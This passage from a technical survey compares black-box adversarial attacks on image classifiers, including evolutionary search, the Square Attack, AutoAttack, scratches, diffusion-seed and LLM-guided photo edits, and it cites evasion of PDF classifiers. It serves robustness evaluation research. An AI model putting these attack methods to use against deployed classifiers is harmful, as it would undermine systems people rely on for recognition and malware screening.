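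The choice of objective affected the number of queries more than the choice between these attacks. Removing the logarithm from the margin in RIBA's objective raised its average on CIFAR-10 from 107 queries to 579.

### The controlled results together

The table lists the tests that come closest to changing one factor at a time. "Space" includes the shape of the steps. Query counts are averages.

| Budget | Attack | What changed | Result | Source |
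|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ResNet-50, labels only, L2 limit | Space: all pixels to low frequencies | Success 43.5% to 56.0% | Shukla and colleagues |
| 1,000 | ResNet-50, labels only, low frequencies | Optimizer: Sign-OPT to Bayesian | Success 56.0% to 66.7% | Shukla and colleagues |
| 1,000 | Inception-v3, four noise parameters | Optimizer: random to Bayesian | Queries 36.3 to 8.4 | Co and colleagues |
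| 1,000 | CIFAR-10, up to 24 pixels | Optimizer: random search to population of two | Success 83.5% to 84.4% | Williams and Li |
| 2,000 | ImageNet, targeted | Optimizer: GenAttack to additive Gaussian process | Success 12% to 60% | Ru and colleagues |
| 10,000 | Inception-v3, bandit attack | Space: pixels to tiles | Success 88.4% to 95.4% | *Prior Convictions* |
| 10,000 | ResNet-50, random search | Space: scattered pixels to squares | Queries 401 to 73 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
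| 10,000 | Face recognition, labels only | Space: all pixels to 45 × 45 grid | Perturbation length 2.5 to 1.1 | Dong and colleagues |
| 10,000 | Inception-v3, tiles | Optimizer: Gaussian (1+1) to CMA-ES | Success 92.8% to 99.2% | Meunier and colleagues |
| 10,000 | ResNet-50, tiles, targeted | Optimizer: NES to CMA-ES | Success 4.2% to 77.1% | Qiu and colleagues |
| 10,000 | ResNet-50, tiles | Optimizer: NES to CBO | Queries 1,054 to 259 | Roith and colleagues |
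| 10,000 | ResNet-50, low frequencies | Optimizer: NES to CBO | Success 91.8% to 33.7% | Roith and colleagues |
| 40,000 | AlexNet, one pixel | Optimizer: Cauchy (1+1) to differential evolution | Success 5.9% to 15.4% | Roith and colleagues |
| 100,000 | Inception-v3, tiles, targeted | Optimizer: NES to CBO | Queries 10,452 to 16,185 | Roith and colleagues |

Restricting the search to tiles, low frequencies or squares helped gradient estimation, evolution strategies and random search, which is evidence that the search space saves the queries. But researchers chose these spaces because they expected them to work, and a poor choice makes an attack less effective. Replacing low-frequency vectors with random ones halved the success rate of the label-only Bayesian attack. In untargeted attacks, a good space can also leave little for the optimizer to improve, since a few random tile patterns already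 fool the classifier on many images. CMA-ES did well on tiles although its covariance matrix had almost no time to adapt.

The choice of optimizer matters more in targeted attacks. Random patterns rarely produce a chosen class, so the attack has to combine many small gains, and a method that wastes queries runs out of budget. The additive Gaussian process had its largest lead over GenAttack in these attacks. On a tight budget, surrogate models have an advantage mainly when there are few values to learn about, as with the four noise parameters. With hundreds of values and 200 queries, the Square Attack did better than Bayesian optimization.

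Several rows mix the optimizer with other choices. NES and CBO differ in how many queries they make per step and in how they use the answers. Sign-OPT also uses some of its queries to measure distances. The way an attack enforces the size limit also affects the query count. On CIFAR-10, diagonal CMA-ES averaged 984 queries when Roith and colleagues clipped its perturbations and 840 when they used the tanh encoding. A stricter test would tune each optimizer separately in each space and give all of them the same starting points. None of the experiments in the table does this, and none combines a surrogate model with the Square Attack's stripes and square steps.

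## Attack strength compared with gradient attacks

A search that needs fewer queries than another is more efficient, but it doesn't necessarily find adversarial examples that a gradient attack would miss. On most networks, a well-run gradient attack finds an adversarial example for nearly every image on which a search succeeds under the same limit on perturbation size, and usually for many more. The main exceptions are networks with misleading gradients and some networks that classify MNIST digits.

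### Counting the images that only one attack breaks

Comparing attack strength requires networks that resist some attacks, because gradient attacks succeed on almost every image when a network is undefended. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduces nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

Success rates alone can't settle it. Suppose a search breaks 40% of images and a gradient attack breaks 50%. The search may have broken only images that the gradient attack also broke, or an entirely different set. In general, if attack A breaks a share a of the images and attack B breaks a share b, then

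max(0, a − b) ≤ share broken only by A ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

With results for each image, researchers can also compute u, the share of images that at least one of the attacks breaks. The share that only A breaks is exactly u − b.

Different gradient attacks don't all break the same images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 network still labeled 51.07% of images correctly after 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but only 49.73% when an image counted as broken if any of several gradient attacks broke it. A search that lowers accuracy by another one or two percentage points may therefore be doing no more than another gradient attack would.

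Transfer to other networks is a second test. If two attacks use perturbations of the same size, but one attack's examples are much more likely to fool networks that it never queried, the two probably exploit different weaknesses.

The form of the perturbations is a third test, but it is evidence about the optimizer only if both attacks use the same search space. A gradient attack could produce the same mosaics as a tiled search by averaging the gradient over each tile.

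### How a weak gradient attack misleads

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because researchers often overestimated the robustness of their defenses. Croce and Hein identified two faults in ordinary projected gradient descent: its fixed step size and its usual loss function.

APGD, a version of PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stalled. It then resumes from the best point so far.

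The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log P(y). When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any label. Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss in which such a constant cancels:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

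Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Like the margin, the numerator compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

One CIFAR-10 network shows how much the loss can matter. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every input value.

| Attack | Images still labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
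| APGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% |
| APGD, targeted version of DLR | 41.16% |
| FAB (another gradient attack) | 40.73% |
| All four attacks together | 40.22% |

FAB alone leaves only 0.51 percentage points more images correctly classified than all four attacks together, so at most that share of images was vulnerable only to the Square Attack. The share seems large when the Square Attack is compared with the first gradient attack alone.

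### GenAttack on defended networks

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack on an Inception-v3 network defended by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, GenAttack reached its target class on 95% of 100 images, compared with 6% for ZOO. GenAttack used a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as it needed on the ordinary network.

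Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on every image, so GenAttack can't have broken any that the white-box attack missed. The result mainly shows that a defense designed against examples transferred from other networks does little to stop a direct search.

Alzantot and colleagues also tested defenses that alter the image before classification. The table gives success rates and median queries for targeted attacks.

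| Defense | L∞ limit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced color depth | 0.05 | 93%, 2,796 | 95%, 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88%, 3,541 | 89%, 23,822 |
| Randomized denoising | 0.15 | 70%, 188,416 | Not tested |

The denoising defense discards half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same input gets different scores each time. GenAttack averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries, which explains its high query count. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier returned the target class three times in a row. The defense also cut accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 80% to 40% unless the network was retrained.

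The JPEG and denoising results use three times the usual limit, so they say less about small perturbations.

On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images with reduced color depth and on none with JPEG compression. Rounding usually removes ZOO's tiny changes to single values, but GenAttack's mutations start at up to 0.02 and change thousands of values at once, so some mutations remain after rounding.

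An attacker with the weights can get around the same obstacle. The attack applies the real transformation t when it computes the network's output, but treats t as the identity when it computes the gradient:

∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at t(x).

The approximation works because t(x) still looks much like x. Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that this gives white-box attacks a high success rate, but point out that the attacker has to know about the transformation. GenAttack's advantage was therefore that it needed neither the weights nor a special gradient for each defense.

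"GenAttack: Practical Black-box Attacks with Gradient-Free Optimization" partly credits the attack's success to its population of candidate images, but the low-frequency boundary attack got past color reduction and JPEG compression with only a random walk.

### Searches that beat projected gradient descent

In two experiments, searches succeeded on more images than a gradient attack did. In the first, *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images, with an L∞ limit of 8/256 and up to 20,000 queries per image for the searches. The table, from the paper's appendix, gives each attack's best result.

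| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious attack | 42.0% | 1,130 |
| CMA-ES, 20 tiles per side | 40.2% | 1,676 |
| Projected gradient descent, white-box | 36.0% | 20 steps |
| Bandit attack | 34.8% | 1,993 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 34.7% | 1,379 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 31.7% | 1,865 |

The parsimonious attack must have broken at least 6% of the images that the gradient attack missed, and CMA-ES at least 4.2%. CMA-ES did no better with 32 tiles per side, which gives every pixel its own value, and fell to about 30% with a coarser grid. Large tiles weakened the attack here, although they work well on undefended networks.

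The paper calls 36% the state of the art for white-box attacks, but the gradient attack used only 20 fixed-size steps. Croce and Hein attacked a similar adversarially trained network at nearly the same limit. The Square Attack made the network misclassify about 39% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 49% for APGD. The searches probably did better because the gradient attack was weak, not because they found images that no gradient attack could find.

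The second experiment used an adversarially trained MNIST network from a public challenge, with an L∞ limit of 0.3. Roith and colleagues report that projected gradient descent, the standard gradient attack, left 89.62% of images correctly classified, compared with 88.53% for consensus-based optimization and 88.25% for the Square Attack. Each search had up to a million queries per image. They conclude that consensus-based optimization can beat gradient attacks on this network, but a stronger white-box method, the Guided Local Attack, left only 88.0% of images correctly classified.

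### Changing the limit and changing the optimizer

In *Adversarial robustness assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2022) ran differential evolution and CMA-ES under L0 and L∞ limits on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The L0 attack could change up to 10 pixels by any amount, and the L∞ attack could change every pixel value by up to 10 on a 0–255 scale. The table gives success rates for ResNet and CapsNet, which have very different architectures.

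| Network and limit | Differential evolution | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 1 pixel | 24% | 12% |
| ResNet, 10 pixels | 79% | 85% |
| ResNet, 1 brightness step | 5% | 33% |
| ResNet, 10 brightness steps | 82% | 83% |
| CapsNet, 1 pixel | 21% | 20% |
| CapsNet, 10 pixels | 57% | 41% |
| CapsNet, 1 brightness step | 11% | 13% |
| CapsNet, 10 brightness steps | 23% | 97% |

Neither differential evolution nor CMA-ES is consistently better under the L0 limit, but CMA-ES is better in every L∞ comparison. On CapsNet, when the attack uses differential evolution, changing 10 pixels appears more dangerous than changing brightness by 10 steps, but the order reverses with CMA-ES.

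In the L∞ attacks, differential evolution also had about 307,000 queries per image, nearly eight times as many as CMA-ES. It used them to run a population of 3,072 for only 100 generations, so a smaller population run for more generations might have done better. As in the tiled attacks, covariance learning is unlikely to explain CMA-ES's lead, because its 39,200 queries would replace only about 0.2% of the starting covariance matrix at the usual settings.

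Kotyan and Vargas used the same optimizer, CMA-ES, under two perturbation limits, which isolates the effect of the limit. They attacked both an ordinary ResNet and one trained on adversarial examples from an L∞ gradient attack. Adversarial training cut the success rate from 76% to 25% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 5 brightness steps, but only from 73% to 66% when it could change up to 5 pixels. At 10 pixels, it made no difference. Training against L∞ perturbations evidently gave little protection against attacks that change only a few pixels.

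In Kotyan and Vargas's tests on ResNet, the two CMA-ES attacks had success rates of 85% and 83% at the highest limits, but about 17% of the images were broken by only one of them. The limits therefore seem to expose different images. But some of this difference may come from search failures, since a second run under the same limit could also break a slightly different set. In another of their tests, the L0 attack broke 16% of images with one pixel but only 12% with three, although three pixels allow every change that one does.

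In the transfer test, examples from the L0 attack fooled other networks somewhat less often than most examples from the L∞ attack. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that vulnerable pixel positions are more specific to each network than small changes across the whole image. The test compared only the two evolutionary attacks, so it doesn't show whether evolutionary examples transfer differently from those made by gradient attacks.

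One comparison of success rates with gradient attacks used a different sample of images. CMA-ES broke 77% of images for ResNet at 5 brightness steps, while projected gradient descent broke 55% at 8. The gradient result looks faulty because taking more gradient steps barely helped. One step broke 52%, and both 10 and 20 steps broke 55%. Vanishing cross-entropy gradients are one possible cause. In the GenAttack experiments, the white-box attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network succeeded on every image, even with chosen target classes.

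### The Square Attack's role in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines three gradient attacks (FAB and two versions of APGD) with the Square Attack, which gets 5,000 queries per image. It counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The Square Attack therefore adds at most the gap between the best gradient attack and the full set. The table shows this gap for several networks that Croce and Hein tested. Its first three result columns give the percentage of images still labeled correctly.

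| Network | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | All four | Most that Square can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 59.54 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, largest gap at 8/255 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 13.84 |
| MNIST, largest gap | 93.56 | 88.00 | 87.99 | 5.57 |
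| ImageNet | 27.7 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 0.1 |

On the most robust CIFAR-10 network, the Square Attack broke about 2,300 of the 10,000 test images, and at most one of them had survived the best gradient attack. Across the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested with perturbations of up to 8/255, the median upper bound on the number of images that the Square Attack broke and the best gradient attack did not was three in 10,000. The bound was 30 in 10,000 or less on 19 of the networks.

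The k-winners-take-all defense is the clearest exception. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the network's output jumps as the input changes, and gradients predict those jumps poorly. The Square Attack lowered accuracy by at least 11.9 percentage points more than any single gradient attack. With more queries and 10 restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The Square Attack uses neither a population nor a surrogate model, so even this result doesn't show that an attack needs either.

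The Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for strongest on the ninth. One of the eight has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under any attack within the limit. The Square Attack reduced that network's accuracy to 93.97%, so a perfect attack could have made it misclassify at most another 0.65% of the images.

AutoAttack remains the usual test. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank 98 robust networks for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit alone. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that including a gradient-free attack reduces the chance that misleading gradients have inflated a result. *QShield* (2026) uses the Square Attack for the same purpose on hybrid quantum-classical networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026)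 keeps the Square Attack in its evaluation and drops FAB as much less effective.

Recent counts of images that only the Square Attack breaks are hard to find. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of eleven robust ImageNet networks by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more than 100-step projected gradient descent did. AutoAttack's better gradient attacks could account for most or all of that difference.

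*DIGN* (2026) compares the Square Attack with a gradient attack on a CIFAR-10 defense that adds noise and filters the image. The gradient attack treated the filter as the identity and left 75.81% of images correctly classified after 20 steps. The Square Attack left 75.69%, but it could evaluate the network up to 100,000 times per image, because each of its 5,000 queries averaged 20 random predictions. These totals don't show whether the two attacks succeeded on the same images.

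## Adversarial inputs other than small pixel noise

An attacker can also draw on an image, change its background or generate a new image. Evolutionary algorithms suit such attacks because they need only a list of numbers to vary and a score for each result. In most published examples, how the change is encoded as numbers seems to matter more than the choice of optimizer. After a larger change, the image may no longer show the original class, in which case the classifier's new answer may be correct. A small L∞ limit mostly avoids this problem.

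### Images that resemble nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that people can't recognize but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. These "fooling images" have no correct class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the best image found so far for every class. At each step, it mutates one of these images and queries the network with the result. The mutated image replaces the current best image for any class in which it gets a higher probability. An image that evolved toward one class can therefore become the starting point for another class.

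Nguyen and colleagues used two encodings. The direct encoding gives every pixel its own color, which takes 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 image. The other uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. Its units apply functions such as sines and Gaussians, which produce repetition and symmetry. For example, a single sine of the horizontal position draws vertical stripes. Evolution changes the connections and adds units over time, so early patterns are simple.

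The table gives the median confidence of the evolved images.

| Encoding | MNIST network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pixels | 99.99% | 21.59% |
| CPPN patterns | 99.99% | 88.11% |

For comparison, the ImageNet network's median confidence on photographs that it classifies correctly is 86.7%.

The pixel search on ImageNet ran for 20,000 generations, four times as many as the CPPN search. It could in principle have produced any of the CPPN patterns, so its median confidence was low because it failed to find fooling images that exist. Gradient ascent also changed pixels directly and reached 99.99% confidence on ImageNet classes, which confirms that the pixel search missed such images. Evolution thus needed a good encoding to reach high confidence, unlike gradient ascent.

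Nguyen and colleagues describe three kinds of image: static from pixel evolution, regular patterns from CPPNs, and a third kind from gradient ascent. The static and the patterns came from the same evolutionary algorithm, so the encoding explains the difference between them. The gradient images may differ from the static partly because pixel evolution began with full-strength random noise, while gradient ascent began with the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. Blurring the image slightly after each gradient step, along with other penalties, also made the gradient images more recognizable.

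The patterns exploit features that different networks share. When Nguyen and colleagues tested them on a second ImageNet network with the same architecture but different initial weights, it gave the same label to 64% of them. Between two different architectures, the agreement was 17% to 21%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Retraining the ImageNet network with 9,000 evolved patterns as an extra class cut the median confidence of newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN pictures that people had bred on a website, so it had evidently learned to detect the style of the CPPN encoding. On MNIST, evolution still found images that fooled the network with high confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

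The claim that people can't recognize the images rests on the researchers' own judgment, since they report no test with other viewers.

### Transparent shapes

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) builds a perturbation from overlapping transparent shapes. Each circle is described by seven numbers for its position, radius, color and transparency, so 100 circles take 700 numbers, compared with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack keeps one parent and creates one child at a time by changing a shape's properties or its place in the stack. It then clips the result to an L∞ limit of 0.05, which is the only safeguard that the image still shows its original class.

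The targeted attack succeeded on 94% to 99% of attempts against three CIFAR-10 networks when it used 100 circles and up to 10,000 queries. It used about 900 to 1,100 queries on average. With five circles, its success rate fell to between 54% and 59%. The attack outperformed GenAttack and NES, which both searched an 8 × 8 grid for each color channel.

The attack doesn't use a population, so a population can't explain this result. The shapes may have helped, but the coarse grid may also have hurt GenAttack's results. In tests by Alzantot and colleagues, GenAttack did about as well as the circles on another CIFAR-10 network at the same limit, although it had a larger query budget.

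Clipping also makes the shapes less distinctive. A strongly colored circle changes many of the pixels beneath it by the maximum of 0.05, so the perturbation probably resembles the patches of the Square Attack, which Williams and Li did not include in their comparison.

### Scratches

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, draw visible scratches instead. Each scratch is a straight line or a Bézier curve:

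B(t) = [(1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)W·P₁ + t²P₂] / [(1 − t)² + 2t(1 − t)W + t²].

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ to P₂ and bends toward P₁, more strongly when W is larger. Differential evolution searches over the ten numbers that describe a curve: six coordinates, W and three color values.

The paper's abstract reports targeted success rates of 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10. Those attacks used a different encoding, in which four curves were fixed at random positions and CMA-ES chose the color of every pixel along them. They also allowed color values outside the range an ordinary image file can store, such as a red brighter than the maximum. All the ImageNet scratches and about 79% of the CIFAR-10 ones used such values. Clipping the ImageNet scratches to valid colors restored the correct label in 66% of cases.

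Scratches with valid colors did less well. The table gives success rates on ResNet-50.

| Images and attack | Shape | One scratch | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Curve | 66.3% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Line | 61.1% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Curve | Not reported | 70% | 73% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Line | Not reported | 33% | 42% |

The paper's text gives two other figures, 60% and 30%, for two lines on ImageNet. On ImageNet, successful attacks took an average of 22,000 to 32,000 queries, and targeted attacks did not converge.

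Jere and colleagues compare their curve attack with the one-pixel attack on VGG-16. Attacks with one curve succeeded on 75.8% of CIFAR-10 images within 2,500 queries, while one-pixel attacks succeeded on 5.6% within 20,000. Both use differential evolution, so the optimizer doesn't explain the gap. But a curve covered an average of 3.8% of the image, or about 39 pixels, so the number of changed pixels may explain more of the gap than the curve shape does.

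Letting the scratches' positions vary seems to have been important. An early version that used CMA-ES with valid colors and fixed positions succeeded only about 2% of the time. Jere and colleagues then made the positions variable but also switched to differential evolution, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

An attack on Microsoft's image-captioning service used three scratches on the image and at most 2,500 queries. In one case, it changed the caption from a passenger jet in the sky to a group of people flying kites.

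The paper reports no test of whether people still recognized the objects, but they probably did on ImageNet, where two curves cover only 0.7% of the image. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, restored the correct label for every ImageNet image with two curves, while JPEG compression restored it for none of them. However, the filter also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images by about four percentage points.

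### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator can change an object's shape, pose or surroundings while keeping the picture realistic. A diffusion model, for example, starts from a list of random numbers, called the seed vector, and gradually turns it into an image of the requested class. Kotyan, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Free*, introduce EvoSeed, which uses CMA-ES to alter the seed:

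minimize P(c | G(z + η, c)), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here c is the requested class, z the original seed, η the change and G the diffusion model. The search stops when the classifier outputs a class other than c.

The table gives success rates for 10,000 seeds whose original images each classifier labeled correctly. The diffusion model produced images like those in CIFAR-10.

| Classifier's training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
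|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Against image corruptions | 67.9% | 87.7% | 94.2% |
| Against L2 attacks | 81.7% | 96.1% | 98.5% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 85.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The networks trained against small perturbations were the easiest to fool. But an attack can count as successful even when the classifier has little confidence in its wrong answer. In one example, the classifier gave "parachute" a probability of 2% and the requested class, "volcano", 1.75%.

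The limit on η is also meant to keep the object recognizable. Earlier work found that seeds that cause errors exist throughout the seed space, but most produce images that don't match the requested class. But the limit applies to the seed, and a small change to a seed can visibly change the picture. Kotyan and colleagues measured image quality with automatic scores for realism and appearance. These scores can't confirm that an image still shows the requested class, because a good picture of a dog would score well even if the request was for a cat.

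Of the images evolved to fool the network trained against L2 attacks, 74% also fooled the one trained against L∞ attacks. The two networks may share a weakness, or some of the images may no longer clearly show the requested class.

As in the tiled attacks, CMA-ES ran for too few generations to learn much about which values should change together, but its covariance matrix still makes it computationally demanding. Kotyan and colleagues found that the practical maximum was 36,864 values, at which the matrix has about 1.36 billion entries.

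One experiment compared EvoSeed with SD-NAE, a white-box attack that uses gradients to change the prompt's internal representation. The experiment used 300 images from another diffusion model.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE, four settings | 36.2% to 42.0% | 22.9% to 28.0% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.1 | 35.5% | 30.6% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.3 | 63.7% | 54.7% |

The paper says that EvoSeed outperforms SD-NAE regardless of the settings, but on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.1, EvoSeed did slightly worse than every version of SD-NAE. The attacks also search different spaces, so EvoSeed's lead at ε = 0.3 doesn't show that CMA-ES is the better optimizer. A fair test would compare CMA-ES with a gradient method that changes the seed under the same limit.

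### A local search in the same latent space

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) does compare two optimizers in one space. It searches the input of a generative adversarial network (GAN), another kind of image generator, with a vector of 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. The more successful of its two fitness functions is

F = (1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − p_k),

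where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities and p_k is the probability of the requested class. This rewards confusion more than error. A confident wrong answer scores 1, while an even split between the correct class and a wrong one scores 1.5.

The paper reports success rates of 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. These are shares of all the images generated during the search, so they aren't comparable with the usual success rate over attacked inputs. As the population converges, many of the images counted can also be near-copies of each other.

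With the same number of evaluations, a local search that repeatedly mutated one vector found 78% as many misclassified images as the population-based search on MNIST and 73% as many on CIFAR-10. Recombination could explain the gap, but the local search may also have taken steps that were too large. Its mutations had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the initial random values. If each mutation changed the whole vector, a typical step was as long as the starting vector.

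According to the paper, people could correctly classify all the generated images, of which there were 1.5 million for MNIST alone, but it describes no test with viewers. It also states no limit on how far the search can move a vector from the values on which the GAN was trained, so some images may not show the requested class.

### Editing a photograph with written instructions

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written instructions for an image editor. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack, published in September 2026, doesn't use an evolutionary algorithm. It works in rounds:

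1. A language model that can also read images, Gemma 4 E4B, proposes three edits, which change the background, the weather, and the materials or colors.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2, applies each edit to the original photograph.
3. The attack queries the classifier with each result and records the margin.
4. A greedy step joins the best instruction to the others, one at a time, and keeps each combination that raises the margin.
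5. The language model sees which edits did best and worst, then proposes new ones.

The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with at most 100 queries each. The averages cover only successful attacks.

| Classifier | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 |
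| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 |

The first round takes up to five queries, so the average successful attack on ResNet-50 ended in the second round. The search therefore used little feedback, so much of the success must come from the edits themselves. The competing attacks mostly made much smaller changes to the images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the search method works.

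There is some evidence from reused instructions that the search helps. Song and colleagues applied instructions found on ConvNeXt to 50 other photographs of the same class. ResNet-50 misclassified 50.1% of the edited photographs, compared with 33.8% when the instructions came from a version without structured guidance or the greedy step. Part of this gap exists because classes without a successful instruction count as failures. Both figures also seem to include photographs that ResNet-50 would have misclassified unedited, and a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet's test photographs.

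The language model also acts as the judge. It compares the original and edited photographs and rejects an edit if the main object has changed or the result looks implausible. Because the same model proposed the edit, it can make the same mistakes when judging it. Repeated search makes this worse. The attack continues until it finds a misclassified image that the judge accepts, so if the judge sometimes misses a changed object, the search will tend to find those cases. A panel of people could measure how often this happens, but the paper relies on automatic scores.

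### When gradients are unavailable

A gradient attack on any of these encodings needs two things. If D turns the parameters z into an image, the chain rule gives

∇_z f(D(z)) = J(z)ᵀ ∇ₓf,

where ∇ₓf is the classifier's gradient with respect to the image, and J(z) records how each pixel changes with each parameter. An attacker without the classifier's weights lacks ∇ₓf, whatever the encoding. The stronger argument for evolution concerns cases where J doesn't exist or isn't useful, since even a white-box attacker then has no gradient to follow.

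An ordinary graphics renderer decides which surface is visible at each pixel, so as an object moves slightly, a pixel may stay the same and then suddenly switch from one surface to another. Changes to structured files are also discrete, because a program either deletes an element or keeps it, and a careless change may produce a file that won't open. Xu, Qi and Evans used genetic programming to search over changes to PDF files in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016). Dong and colleagues make the same point in their survey about prompts and other discrete or structured inputs.

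Researchers can often replace a step that has no useful derivative with a smooth one. Diffusion models and GANs are already neural networks, and SD-NAE uses gradients through a diffusion model. A CPPN's output varies smoothly with its connection weights, and procedural noise patterns vary smoothly with most of their parameters.

An ordinary drawing program treats each pixel as covered or uncovered by a scratch, so the derivative of the pixel values with respect to the scratch's position is zero almost everywhere. A differentiable rasterizer instead makes a pixel's value depend on how much of it the scratch covers. If the scratch covers the left 40% of a pixel and its edge moves right by a tenth of a pixel, the coverage rises to 50%, which gives the attack a gradient to follow.

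Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, use such a rasterizer to optimize black Bézier curves by gradient descent. The loss is

L = Σ log P(y | x with curves tᵢ(V)) + α · A(V).

V contains the curves' control points, and each tᵢ slightly shifts or distorts the curves at random. A(V) is the share of the image the curves cover. The attack leaves out the area penalty until it first succeeds, then adds it to make the drawing smaller. Nara and Matsui found that trying to fool the classifier and shrink the drawing together from the start often failed.

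The random distortions are meant to keep the curves effective when people copy them imprecisely. Twenty people redrew successful curves by hand on a tablet, and the researchers checked whether the copies still fooled the classifier. In one case, three small circles made ResNet-50 label a helicopter as an airplane, and hand-drawn circles had the same effect on other helicopter photographs. This tests whether people can reproduce an attack, not whether they still see a helicopter.

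Gradient-free search keeps some advantages even when the encoding is differentiable. The gradient for a curve depends only on pixels along its edges, so it gives no information about a sensitive region elsewhere in the image. Gradient descent also leaves the number of curves and the set of units in a CPPN fixed, unless another procedure adds or removes them. For structured files, a smooth approximation may produce a solution that keeps 40% of an element, which the attacker has to round to a valid choice. The attacker then has to query the classifier again, because the rounded file may no longer fool it.
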